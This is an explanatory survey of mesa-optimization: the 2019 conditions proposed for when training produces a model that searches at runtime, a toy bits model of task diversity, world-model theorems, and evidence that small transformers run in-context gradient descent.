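# When training produces a mesa-optimizer: task diversity, simplicity bias, capacity and runtime computation

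## What a mesa-optimizer is and which conditions have been proposed

A mesa-optimizer is a machine-learning model that does its own optimization when it runs, such as searching over possible plans. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and asked under what conditions training would produce such a model. They chose the prefix "mesa" as the counterpart of "meta" because a meta-optimizer sits above the optimizer it tunes, while a mesa-optimizer sits below the optimizer that produced it.

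The optimizer above it is ordinary training. Engineers do not write out a neural network's behaviour rule by rule. They choose an architecture, which fixes the form of the computation and leaves open a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. They also choose a loss function, which measures how badly the network's outputs miss the desired ones. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then sets the parameters. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, and shifts the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers it:

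θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. After many steps, the engineers stop training, freeze the parameters and use the network.

Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for parameter settings that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. It produces an algorithm stored in the parameters, but the loss function does not determine what kind of algorithm. The network might recall memorized answers, apply rules of thumb, or generate options and pick the best one each time it runs. In the last case, the network is a mesa-optimizer. The term refers to the whole network, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a separate agent inside it.

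### Optimizing and having been optimized

Under the 2019 definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of options (outputs, plans, policies, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its effects. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer searched among possible shapes. An ordinary image classifier usually isn't an optimizer either, because although training optimized it for low error, it doesn't optimize anything when it labels a picture.

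The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), which credits Abram Demski with it. Filan was arguing against defining optimizers by their effects, so that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity would be much lower without the system. Under that definition, the cap optimizes for water in the bottle, and Filan's liver optimizes his bank balance, because he could earn nothing without it. He wanted a criterion that someone could apply by reading a program's source code before running it. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed one.

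Two programs that play tic-tac-toe illustrate the distinction. The first follows a short list of rules, such as completing a line if possible, otherwise blocking the opponent's line if there is a threat, and otherwise taking the centre. The second holds only the rules of the game and a score for each result, say 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. At every turn it simulates each available move and every possible continuation until the game ends, then picks the move whose worst outcome is best. Both can play perfectly, and they could even make the same move in every position, so someone who saw only the moves could not tell them apart. Only the second is an optimizer, because the first relies on precomputation, meaning that a person or a training process worked out good play beforehand and stored the result. Hubinger and colleagues use tic-tac-toe as an example of a task that gives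 training no reason to produce a program that searches, because simple rules already suffice.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said the main reason to define a mesa-optimizer by its internal mechanism is that models with different mechanisms can be indistinguishable by their behaviour. Training mostly scores outputs, so two models with the same outputs on the training data get the same score, even if one searches and the other follows heuristics, and even if they would behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs. Which one training produces depends on the inductive bias of the training set-up, its tendency to arrive at one kind of solution rather than another that scores equally well. Working out which kind it favours requires knowing how compact a search procedure is, how much computation it uses and how easily training can reach it in small steps, none of which can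 be learned from a description of behaviour alone.

### How networks compute

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, with the parameters fixed. In a plain network, each layer runs once per pass, so the number of layers limits how many steps the network can perform in sequence. A recurrent network feeds part of its internal activity back into itself at the next step, so it can carry information forward and continue a computation over time. A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, passes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a fixed stack of layers. An operation called attention lets each position use information from others. To generate text, a transformer makes a forward pass for each new token, then adds that token to its input for the next pass.

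In-context learning means a model gets better at a task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. In reinforcement learning, a model acts in an environment, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Hubinger and colleagues wrote mostly with reinforcement learning in mind, though they thought optimization might arise in any learned system expressive enough to carry it out.

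### The conditions of 2019

They sorted their conditions into features of the task and features of the base optimizer, which for them includes the network's architecture.

| Condition | What it refers to | Proposed effect on mesa-optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | Most situations the model meets are new to it | Favours |
| Compressible policies | Good behaviour is long to list but short to generate | Favours |
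| Human modelling | Success depends on predicting people, who often optimize | Favours |
| Reachability | Small, mostly improving steps lead to a searching algorithm | Favours (a precondition) |
| Capacity | The model can represent a wide range of algorithms | Favours |
| Simplicity bias | Training leans towards solutions with a short description | Favours |
| State | The model can store information and read it back as it runs | Favours |
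| Task restriction | Training covers only a narrow job | Disfavours |
| Time penalties | Training discourages long computation at runtime | Disfavours |
| Hard-coded search | Engineers build the search procedure in themselves | Disfavours |

Some rows include a worked illustration: varied tasks have a formula, compression has a maze, and time penalties have a conjecture about minimal Boolean circuits. Unlike the other conditions, reachability is a precondition. If half a search procedure doesn't improve performance, gradient descent may never build the other half, however useful the full procedure would be.

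Capacity is the hardest condition to define. The forum version of the text, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, used the term "algorithmic range" instead, and a co-author explained in the comments that they cared more about which general procedures a model could learn than about its number of layers. For example, a lookup table with enough entries can store any finite set of answers, but it never searches. Small size can also favor mesa-optimization, because a small model under pressure to perform has to fit its policy into few parameters, which Hubinger and colleagues count as a source of simplicity bias. A result about "capacity" may thus concern the number of parameters, the number of layers or the type of architecture, and these may not all have the same effect.

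None of the ten rests on an experiment. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately offered theoretical considerations because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They thought researchers would probably need an artificial set-up built for the purpose to produce it sooner, and would still struggle to recognize it, because people could read so little from a network's internals and "optimizer" had no precise general definition. The closest existing work they knew of was in meta-learning, where researchers had trained networks on many different reinforcement-learning problems and claimed that the networks had learned to run a learning procedure of their own.

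Two years later, on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger could still only guess that most trained systems at the time probably lacked this internal structure. OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, looked as if it was trying to win, but he suspected that it consisted largely of heuristics, with perhaps a little search.

### Strict and loose readings

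How much evidence there is for each of these conditions depends on what counts as a mesa-optimizer. Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, points out that the 2019 definition covers only part of what people call optimization. It covers selection, in which a process can try out explicitly given options and get feedback on each, but not control, in which a system follows a single path through the world and steers by feedback along the way. A thermostat is a controller. A guided missile probably is too, since it may track its target with a simple model of the world and still compute its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives. A conventional chess program does both, because every move in the game counts and it picks each one by evaluating many candidates. Demski thinks that systems begin to resemble agents somewhere before they reach explicit search, though he does not call the narrow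 definition a mistake.

On the strict reading, a network is a mesa-optimizer only if, at runtime, it compares alternatives and scores them by an objective that it represents. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that this excludes even humans, whom Hubinger and colleagues present as an example of optimizers that evolution produced. It argues that most human choices run on habit, and that a person who does deliberate usually weighs only the three or four options left after heuristics have discarded the rest. One reply to that post imagines a prisoner who spends an hour a day planning an escape and otherwise lives like everyone else, and argues that his jailers should worry about him nearly as much as about a prisoner who plans all day. If that is right, the label can be useful even when search explains only some of a system's behaviour, and people qualify. On AXRP, Hubinger similarly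 says that people clearly search at least some of the time, but he calls them a non-central example.

Under a looser reading, any learning or planning at runtime counts as mesa-optimization, even if it is thoroughly mixed with heuristics. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues for something close to this. It gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a proper tree search and relies on intuitions shaped by years of slower searching. On this view, current networks probably combine fragments of search with many shortcuts, to varying degrees, and there is no threshold at which mesa-optimization begins. The post also notes that a loose criterion could count a single attention layer as search, because attention scans many inputs and reweights them. It calls this description technically defensible but unhelpful.

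The choice of reading affects whether the proposed conditions apply, as well as which networks count as mesa-optimizers. The 2019 arguments rely on search being a short procedure that works in many situations and uses computation each time it runs. A network that adapts to its input at runtime without searching may or may not share these properties. An experiment could therefore show that varied training tasks produce runtime learning without showing whether they produce anything that compares options.

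### Behaviour, probes and interventions

Evidence that a network searches at runtime comes in three grades. The weakest is behavioural, such as a network solving problems unlike those it trained on or doing better when given more time. One well-studied network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that its solve rate rises by 4.7% if it receives the first image of a puzzle ten times before play continues. A planner would be expected to benefit from this delay, but a set of heuristics that needs several rounds to settle might benefit too.

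A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular piece of information, such as the direction in which a box will later move, from a network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To illustrate the difference, Filan described on AXRP a hypothetical program with a variable called "my_utility", which holds the length of a path through a maze, and another misleadingly called "my_maximizer", which holds a function that minimizes. The program finds the shortest path, but someone who could read the variable names and not the operations would conclude that it was looking for the longest.

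Researchers can test directly whether a network uses a representation by intervening, which means changing an activation and observing whether the output changes as predicted. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the methods. It first probes for plan-related concepts, then examines how plans form inside the network, and finally alters the plan representations to see whether the agent carries out the altered plan.

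A clean intervention can show that a stored plan drives the next move, but this does not satisfy the strict reading, because the plan might come from a lookup or a fixed rule without the network considering any alternative. *Interpreting Emergent Planning* therefore requires a planner to form plans, evaluate their consequences, and use the plans to guide its actions. Evaluation is the hardest of these to demonstrate, because researchers have to observe the network dropping or improving a bad plan, and they may have to trace the mechanism through the weights, as Taufeeque and colleagues tried to do for Sokoban.

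## The argument from varied environments

Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 formula for varied tasks concerns whether good behaviour is precomputed during training or worked out by the trained model when it meets a situation. They argue that the more the situations differ, the more there is to gain from working it out at runtime.

### Counting optimization in bits

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization by how far it narrows a set of possibilities, counting each halving as one bit. Choosing one policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) out of 1,024 takes ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Guaranteeing a certain level of performance requires ruling out the policies that fall short of it, and they hypothesize that this always takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits by selecting a well-tuned network, or the network can supply them by selecting well-tuned actions.

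It is harder to apply this measure to a real network. A reader of the forum version, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, asked how many times gradient descent halves the search space, and a reply suggested this definition, where L is the loss that training reached:

bits = −log₂(share of all parameter settings whose loss is L or lower)

If one parameter setting in a million does as well as the trained network, training has supplied about 20 bits. According to the reply, this definition isn't rigorous, because the parameter space is infinite and continuous, and a "share" of it has no fixed meaning. Hubinger and colleagues assume only that the number of bits is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Their model can therefore indicate the direction of an effect but not its size in an actual training run.

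### The model and two examples

Suppose an environment consists of N different instances, each of which requires its own policy. Training supplies P bits of optimization in total. The trained model carries out x bits of search at runtime in whichever instance it faces, and training has to spend f(x) bits to find a model that can do this. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the model's behaviour. Training has to divide this tuning among all N instances, whereas the model can devote its whole runtime search to the instance at hand. Each instance therefore receives

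(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training arrives at the x that makes this total as large as possible, subject to f(x) ≤ P.

A small increase in x adds the same amount to every instance and takes away f′(x)/N in tuning, where f′(x) is the cost of one more bit of search. If the best x lies between zero and the largest affordable value, gain and loss balance there:

1 − f′(x)/N = 0, so f′(x) = N

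This point is a maximum if each further bit of search takes more optimization power to produce than the last. As N grows, bits that take more optimization power become worth producing, because the tuning given up for them would have been spread more thinly.

The 2019 text doesn't specify the shape of f, so the function used here is only an illustration. Let P = 1,000 and f(x) = x². Then f′(x) = 2x, and the optimum is x = N/2. With 40 instances, training uses 400 bits to build a model that does 20 bits of search, and spreads the other 600 over the instances at 15 bits each. The total is 35 bits per instance, against 25 without search. With 10 instances, the optimum is only 5 bits of search, and the total is 102.5 bits per instance, against 100 without search. Some search helps at every N in this example, because the first fraction of a bit of search uses almost none of P.

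That is unrealistic if a search procedure is useless until most of it is in place. Suppose instead that a model needs 500 bits to do any search at all, plus 5 more for each bit of search, so f(x) = 500 + 5x, and that limits on runtime computation cap x at 20. A model that searches up to the cap uses 600 bits, which leaves 400 for tuning.

| Instances (N) | Bits per instance without search (1,000/N) | Bits per instance with 20 bits of search (400/N + 20) |
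|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 24 |

Here each bit of search takes the same amount of optimization to build after a fixed start-up amount, so the condition f′(x) = N no longer locates the optimum. Below 30 instances it is best to have no search, and above 30 it is best to have as much as the cap allows. More generally, x bits of search are better than none when x is greater than f(x)/N. P cancels out of this comparison, so in the model a longer training run doesn't make search more worthwhile, and P only determines whether training can build it.

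Both columns fall as N grows. With search, the total stays above x because only the tuning term shrinks towards zero, but search doesn't make a varied environment easy.

### How far the assumptions hold

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most important is that every instance needs a completely distinct policy, since this is why training has to divide its effort by N. But real tasks overlap, and if 100 instances fall into ten groups that can each share one set of heuristics, training divides its effort by only 10. In the start-up-cost example, search then goes from being the better choice (24 bits against 10) to the worse one (60 against 100).

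A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* raised this problem using GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. When tasks share so much, adding more of them can make training more worthwhile, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts. The commenter wasn't completely sure of the point, but it shows that the number of policies the instances require is the quantity that matters, and this may be far smaller than the number of instances.

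Another commenter, replying to someone who had claimed that heuristics are enough for any level of performance, invented a game in which they seem to be no help. Two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string, and after each turn SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, scrambles it. The first player wins if the string begins with a binary 1 after ten turns. What a player learns from one string doesn't carry over to the next, but a program can find the best move by checking at most 1,024 sequences of moves. The person who had made the claim then restricted it to "realistic" tasks and admitted to not knowing how to define them.

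Chess is harder to classify. Hubinger and colleagues think that a network trained to play chess well, with reasonable limits on computation, would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. The same sceptic expected that a large enough collection of heuristics could also play well. The best evidence in the exchange came from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which combines a trained network with a search procedure written by its engineers. According to one reply, the network without that procedure plays at about the level of an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the network might do some search internally, as the person who gave the figure suspected.

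The model also assumes that f(x) doesn't depend on N, so that a good searcher is equally hard to find however varied the environment is. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. One commenter called this plainly false for any realistic optimizer, because practical search depends on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way connections is easy if the network has no loops but hard in general, so a method that exploits the absence of loops may fail elsewhere. In reply, a co-author agreed that the difficulty varies, but expected environments to differ mostly in how much optimization they require and less in how hard it is to build an optimizer.

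The argument still works if f changes as N grows. Search is favoured when x is greater than f(x)/N, so more variety still favours search as long as f(x), the optimization power needed to build it, grows more slowly than N. If f(x) grows in proportion to N, f(x)/N stays the same and extra variety makes no difference. Which case is more realistic probably depends on whether new instances differ in their details, which a single search procedure can handle, or in their basic rules.

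Adding the two kinds of bits assumes that they do not overlap. If training has already ruled out most of the bad moves, a search that rules them out again adds nothing. The commenter who objected to a constant f also pointed out that avoiding this duplication requires building what was already learned in training into the optimizer. That presumably makes the optimizer more specialized and harder to find.

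N has no unique value either. One environment might keep the same broad layout and randomize the details, while another has two very different layouts with little variation within each, and it is unclear which contains more instances. Hubinger and colleagues answer that one can hold variety constant at every level but one and consider the effect of changing that one. This allows comparisons between more and less variety, but a threshold such as 30 instances still depends on how one counts them.

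They also acknowledge that limited runtime computation caps x. If a task requires 30 bits per instance and the model can do only 20 bits of search, the model fails in a sufficiently varied environment with or without search. Even where search would help, it may fail the reachability condition. In the 100-instance example where the first 500 bits put into search bring no return, search more than doubles the total, but those first 500 bits only reduce tuning.

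### The comparison with evolution

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their argument with biological evolution, which they treat as a base optimizer that selects organisms for reproductive success. Plants follow policies that evolution tuned directly, and these have to be simple because evolution's optimization is spread across a very wide range of conditions. Animals with nervous systems can also do some optimization of their own, using immediate information. Humans do enough of it to find good policies in situations their ancestors never faced, and to build things like computers.

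*Risks from Learned Optimization* presents evolution as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and says the analogy isn't expected to withstand intense scrutiny. It still makes it plausible that a selection process without foresight can produce something that plans. It is weaker evidence that varied environments favor planning, because plants live in the same varied world as animals and have flourished without planning. In the formula's terms, building search may take too much optimization power in an organism without neurons.

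Evolution also differs from gradient descent in that it selects DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets each parameter directly. Hubinger and colleagues call the DNA an "information funnel" and think it creates pressure towards brains that can be described compactly. They expect compression, like varied environments, to favour search. Human planning could therefore be due to the funnel, the varied environment or both, and we can't tell which from a single evolutionary history.

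### Restricting tasks and modelling people

If variety favours search, narrower training should make search less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could build many separate AI services, each trained for a restricted task, which together might match the abilities of one general system. Each service would have a smaller N. In the start-up-cost example, a service that faces 10 instances does better without search, while a general system that faces 100 does better with it.

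However, a narrow job can still contain a lot of variety. Chess players soon reach positions they have never seen, and Hubinger and colleagues count chess among the diverse, branching tasks that favour search. They also think that one long maze could be enough to favour a search procedure if training is biased towards compact policies. To work, a restriction would therefore have to limit the range of situations within each job as well as the number of jobs, which would make the services less useful.

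Nobody seems to have tested the proposal directly. A direct test would train one general network and a matching set of narrow ones, then look for search inside each. The closest experiments vary the number of regression problems in a network's training data and detect learning at runtime, not search.

The human-modelling condition rests on the idea that, to predict people well, a network may need to represent how someone weighs options and picks one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could then use the same machinery to choose its own outputs. One forum commenter doubted this inference and tested it by replacing "optimization" with other words. A system that can reason about photosynthesis can't use that ability to photosynthesize, and a system that reasons abstractly about arithmetic may use different machinery from the kind that carries out calculations. The commenter allowed that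 optimization might be an exception because it is so generic.

Another commenter objected that the argument conflates two ways of modelling people. A network might simulate human judgement to predict its surroundings, such as what a driver will do next. It might instead come to reason like a person, with human-like goals, because this is a good way to reproduce what people say or decide. A network that reasons like a person is a mesa-optimizer to the extent that people are optimizers. A network that only simulates people contains the machinery for optimization but might never apply it to its own choices. One reply argued that a network that has learned such machinery can put it to any use, but this shows only that such reuse is possible, not that training would favour it.

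In the same discussion, a participant thought that imitation of human reasoning was more likely in distinctly human tasks, such as judging criminal cases or writing fiction, and described the whole argument as speculative. Hubinger and colleagues add that modelling people could help wherever people produced the training data, even if the task doesn't mention them. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and that text is also extremely varied. If a language model turned out to search, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the text's variety or its human origin was responsible. Separating the two would require equally varied training data that doesn't come from people, and no direct test of this appears to exist.

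### Hard tasks and weak learners

A broader argument, raised in forum discussion of language models, applies to any sufficiently hard task. If the learning algorithm is weak compared with the task, training can't have worked out good behaviour in advance, so a model that succeeds must work out much of its behaviour at runtime. On this view, human-quality text is so hard to produce without anything like planning that a model that produces it probably plans. In the 2019 model's terms, if success takes 30 bits per instance and tuning supplies only 10, the other 20 must come from search. The person who proposed the argument thought it very unclear how much weight it deserved.

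The formula also suggests a reason to doubt the argument, because a weak learner has a small P and must use part of it to build the search procedure. In the example where search takes 500 bits to set up, a learner with fewer bits couldn't build one at all. The argument also depends on knowing that a task is too hard for heuristics, and the disagreement over chess suggests that people are not good at judging this in advance.

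### World models in general agents

Even if training produces a search procedure, the search will work only as well as its predictions. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* pointed out that search generalizes to new situations only if the system can determine which options it has, what each would lead to and how good the outcome would be. AlphaZero can predict the consequences of its moves perfectly because its engineers gave it the rules of the game. A network that has to act in an unfamiliar environment needs a learned world model, a representation that predicts how the environment will respond to the network's actions.

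Later theorems establish conditions under which a capable agent must have a model of its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that have to make good decisions after a known change in their environment, without retraining. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment. To decide well without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent performs nearly optimally under a large enough set of such changes, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its decisions, and an exact one if the agent is optimal. The proof covers only decisions that don't themselves affect the environment, which leaves out most planning problems, although they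 expect that the result can be extended.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents whose actions do change their environment. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence, and it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. For any state and action, an observer can then estimate the probability p that a particular next state follows, with an error of at most

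√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and an optimal agent (δ = 0), the maximum error is 0.1 at n = 51 and 0.01 at n = 5,001.

The observer obtains the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that an action leads to a certain state 35% of the time and that the agent has to take this action 20 times. With its first move, the agent bets either that the state will follow at most k times or that it will follow more than k times. An optimal agent chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 upwards. From this switch, the observer can estimate the probability as 7 out of 20 without looking inside the agent.

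The proof requires competence on only a small set of such goals, but they must extend over several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without a world model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the models they recovered from the agent became more accurate as it learned to handle longer goals, even though it failed completely at some of them.

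*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't observe the full state of their environment. The proof for limited observation includes an optimal agent that makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. This agent has to know which option is more likely to succeed, but it has no plan for how to succeed. Moving at random is good enough because the agent has unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slow success counted for less.

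None of these theorems shows that general agents search. Richens and colleagues say that theirs proves the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof relies only on behaviour, so even an enormous lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) also distinguishes a world model, which predicts, from a planner, which chooses actions, and gives video models as examples of prediction without a planner. Even planning doesn't have to involve search. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* points out that a system can combine knowledge of its goal with knowledge of the world by other means, such as a calculation that resembles calculus.

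The theorems could still strengthen the 2019 argument by lowering f(x). If an agent has to learn how its environment works in order to be general at all, training has already produced part of what a search procedure needs. But this lowers f(x) only if the network holds the knowledge in a form that the search procedure can use. It might not, even though an outside observer can extract the knowledge through a long series of questions.

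A stronger theorem would show from an agent's behaviour that it contains both a world model and a search process. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* calls this a major goal that nobody had reached, and the project behind *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* ended before its members found and proved such a theorem. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, a topic page last edited in March 2026, still presents the question as open. A commenter on *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* suggests testing a program in many environments while accounting for its size and running time. A size limit would rule out the enormous table, but the commenter has only a hunch that this approach could reveal internal structure.

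## Transformers that run gradient descent on their input

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained small transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, and concluded that the networks had learned to run a form of gradient descent during the forward pass. This gradient descent adjusts a second, much smaller model, which the network builds from its input and holds in its activations, while the network's own parameters stay fixed. The researchers call this mechanism a mesa-optimizer, following Hubinger and colleagues.

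### A gradient step written as attention

Suppose the input contains examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and a query x_q whose y is unknown. Linear regression predicts w·x and looks for the weights w with the smallest squared error on the examples:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At w = 0 every prediction is zero, so the gradient is −Σ yᵢxᵢ, and one step of size η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the query is then

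w·x_q = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q)

An attention layer computes a sum of this form. It derives a key and a value from each position in the input and a query from the current position. It multiplies the query by each key to get a weight, then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ and the layer scales the result by η, its output is the prediction after one gradient step. The match is exact for linear attention, which uses the products of query and key directly as weights. Standard transformers first apply softmax, which turns the products into positive weights that add up to one.

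With the example points (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.1 and a query of 3, the right answer is 6, because both points lie on the line y = 2x. The first layer computes 0.1 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 3.0. This corresponds to w = 1, which leaves errors of 1 and 2 on the two examples. The layer can replace the original y values in the example positions with these errors. A second layer can then attend to the errors and add 0.1 × (1×1×3 + 2×2×3) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5. A third layer brings it to 5.25, and each further layer adds another step that halves the remaining distance to 6.

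A step size of 0.2 would have reached 6 in one step, because 0.2 is 1/(1² + 2²). The best step size therefore depends on the inputs, which change from one context to the next. When x has several dimensions, a single step size may not suit all of them. Preconditioning deals with this by rescaling the inputs before the step, ideally by the inverse of the matrix Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that a stack of linear attention layers can approximate this rescaling, more closely with each layer, and that one gradient step afterwards comes close to the best possible fit.

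They needed this second construction because of causal masking, the rule that each position in a next-item predictor can use only itself and earlier positions. In the example, the first point's update would use only that point, so its error after one layer would be 1.8 instead of 1. The second layer would then predict 4.74 instead of 4.5, and the fourth would overshoot 6. Stacking the one-step layer thus produces a distorted version of gradient descent, which they expect to be slower in general than ordinary gradient descent.

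### What training on sequences produced

The training sequences came from simulated physical-style systems in which each state determines the next, apart from some random noise. In the simplest case, the next observation is

sₜ₊₁ = W\*sₜ + noise

where W\* is a random rotation-like matrix. To predict well, a network has to estimate W\* from the part of the sequence it has seen, using each pair of neighbouring observations as a training example. In a second kind of system, the network saw only a partial view of the state. In a third, the state passed through a small random neural network before W\* acted on it.

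Von Oswald and colleagues drew a new W\* for every sequence, so a network could not reach the lowest loss by memorizing one matrix. In the 2019 formula for varied tasks, this corresponds to an unlimited number of instances N, but all instances share the same basic rule, so one fitting procedure works for all of them. This is close to the most favourable case for runtime computation. All the training sets were this varied, so the results don't show how much variety the networks needed.

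The clearest result comes from a network with a single linear attention layer, whose input already combined each observation with the previous one, as the theory requires. After training, its weights almost exactly matched the theoretically derived pattern, and its loss matched that of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size and starting point. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the weights of such a small network are the whole algorithm.

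Six-layer linear networks were harder to interpret. Their trained weights were so regular that 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 with almost no loss in performance, and averaging the original weights with the compressed ones also did little damage. But von Oswald and colleagues found it difficult to connect the compressed formula exactly to their theoretical construction, so they turned to probes. They used one set of probes to predict the next observation from each layer's activations and another to predict the preconditioned input. Both became more accurate in later layers and with longer contexts, as expected if the network progressively improves its fit and its preconditioning. However, the first set of probes might show the same pattern in any network that gradually works out a good prediction.

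The same probes gave similar results in standard transformers with softmax attention and nonlinear layers. These networks received one observation at a time, so they first had to assemble the training pairs. From the first layer's output at position 50, a probe could recover observation 49 almost perfectly, but not much before that. When the network received only part of the state, the probe could recover observations from further back. The theory also predicts this, because if the state has 15 coordinates and each observation supplies 5 numbers, a linear predictor needs at least three consecutive observations to capture the state.

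A rival explanation is that the network finds earlier observations similar to the current one and predicts whatever followed them. Researchers had already found attention circuits of this kind, called induction heads, in language models. Such matching needs softmax to pick out the closest items, so von Oswald and colleagues tested whether the networks depended on softmax. They replaced one softmax layer with a linear attention layer trained to reproduce its outputs. When the observations had enough dimensions, the replacement made little difference except in the first layer, which does the copying. Similarity matching also gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, while least-squares fitting hardly does.

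Replacing a layer is an intervention and gives evidence against pure matching, but it doesn't directly show that the network uses a fitted model. A more direct test would change the estimate of W\* in the activations and check whether the predictions change accordingly.

The remaining evidence is behavioural. Transformers with three and seven layers improved with context length in almost the same way as three and seven steps of the theoretical algorithm, although von Oswald and colleagues had tuned that algorithm for accuracy, not to match the transformers. They also designed a "mesa-layer" that solves the least-squares problem outright, and a network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer predicted better than the seven-layer transformers. This confirms that least squares suits the task, but it doesn't show that the ordinary transformers were solving least squares, because a good built-in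 solver would help whatever algorithm they used.

The networks made a more informative error on ordinary regression, a task they had never trained on. After training on dynamical systems, they received regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. Their predictions got slightly worse at first, then improved as more examples arrived. A network that treats every neighbouring pair as an example would learn from the meaningless pair (y₁, x₂) as well as from (x₁, y₁). Least squares fitted to the same mixture of real and meaningless pairs showed the same early rise in error. Adding a trained separator token after each real pair improved the networks' predictions considerably.

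### When training finds the gradient step

Training may not find gradient descent even if a layer can represent it. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied mathematically whether training finds it in a network with one linear attention layer. Each sequence follows xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ without noise, where W is a diagonal matrix, drawn at random for each sequence, that rotates each coordinate separately in the complex plane. They train the network with gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

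They proved that the outcome depends on how the first vector of each sequence, x₁, is distributed. The sufficient condition is

E[xᵢ · xⱼᵖ · xₖ^q · xₗʳ] = 0

for any different coordinates i, j, k and l of x₁ and any whole-number powers p, q and r, including zero. In words, if one coordinate appears to the first power in a product with up to three others, the product must average to zero. In addition, the quantities κ₁ = E[xⱼ⁴], κ₂ = E[xⱼ⁶] and κ₃ = Σ E[xⱼ²xₘ⁴], summed over every m other than j, must be finite and the same for every coordinate j. Independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero satisfy all of this.

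Under this condition, all but two numbers in the relevant weights stay at zero throughout training. One of them, a, scales the comparison between the query and the keys, and the other, b, scales the values. They change according to

da/dτ = b(c₂ − c₁ab)  and  db/dτ = a(c₂ − c₁ab)

where τ is training time and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the data. Training stops when ab = c₂/c₁, and the network then performs one gradient step from W = 0 on the squared error over its context, with a step size proportional to ab.

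The equations also show a small version of the reachability problem. If a and b both start at zero, neither changes, because each is useful only when the other is non-zero. Zheng and colleagues assume that both start at non-zero values and that all the other relevant weights start at zero, so their proof begins with the algorithm's basic structure already in place. In simulations that started from small random weights instead, training still found the same diagonal structure, though with a different step size for each coordinate. Once a and b are non-zero, training soon reduces the loss, because even one crude step of gradient descent predicts better than always guessing zero. The initial obstacle that could make search unreachable in the 2019 model is therefore small here.

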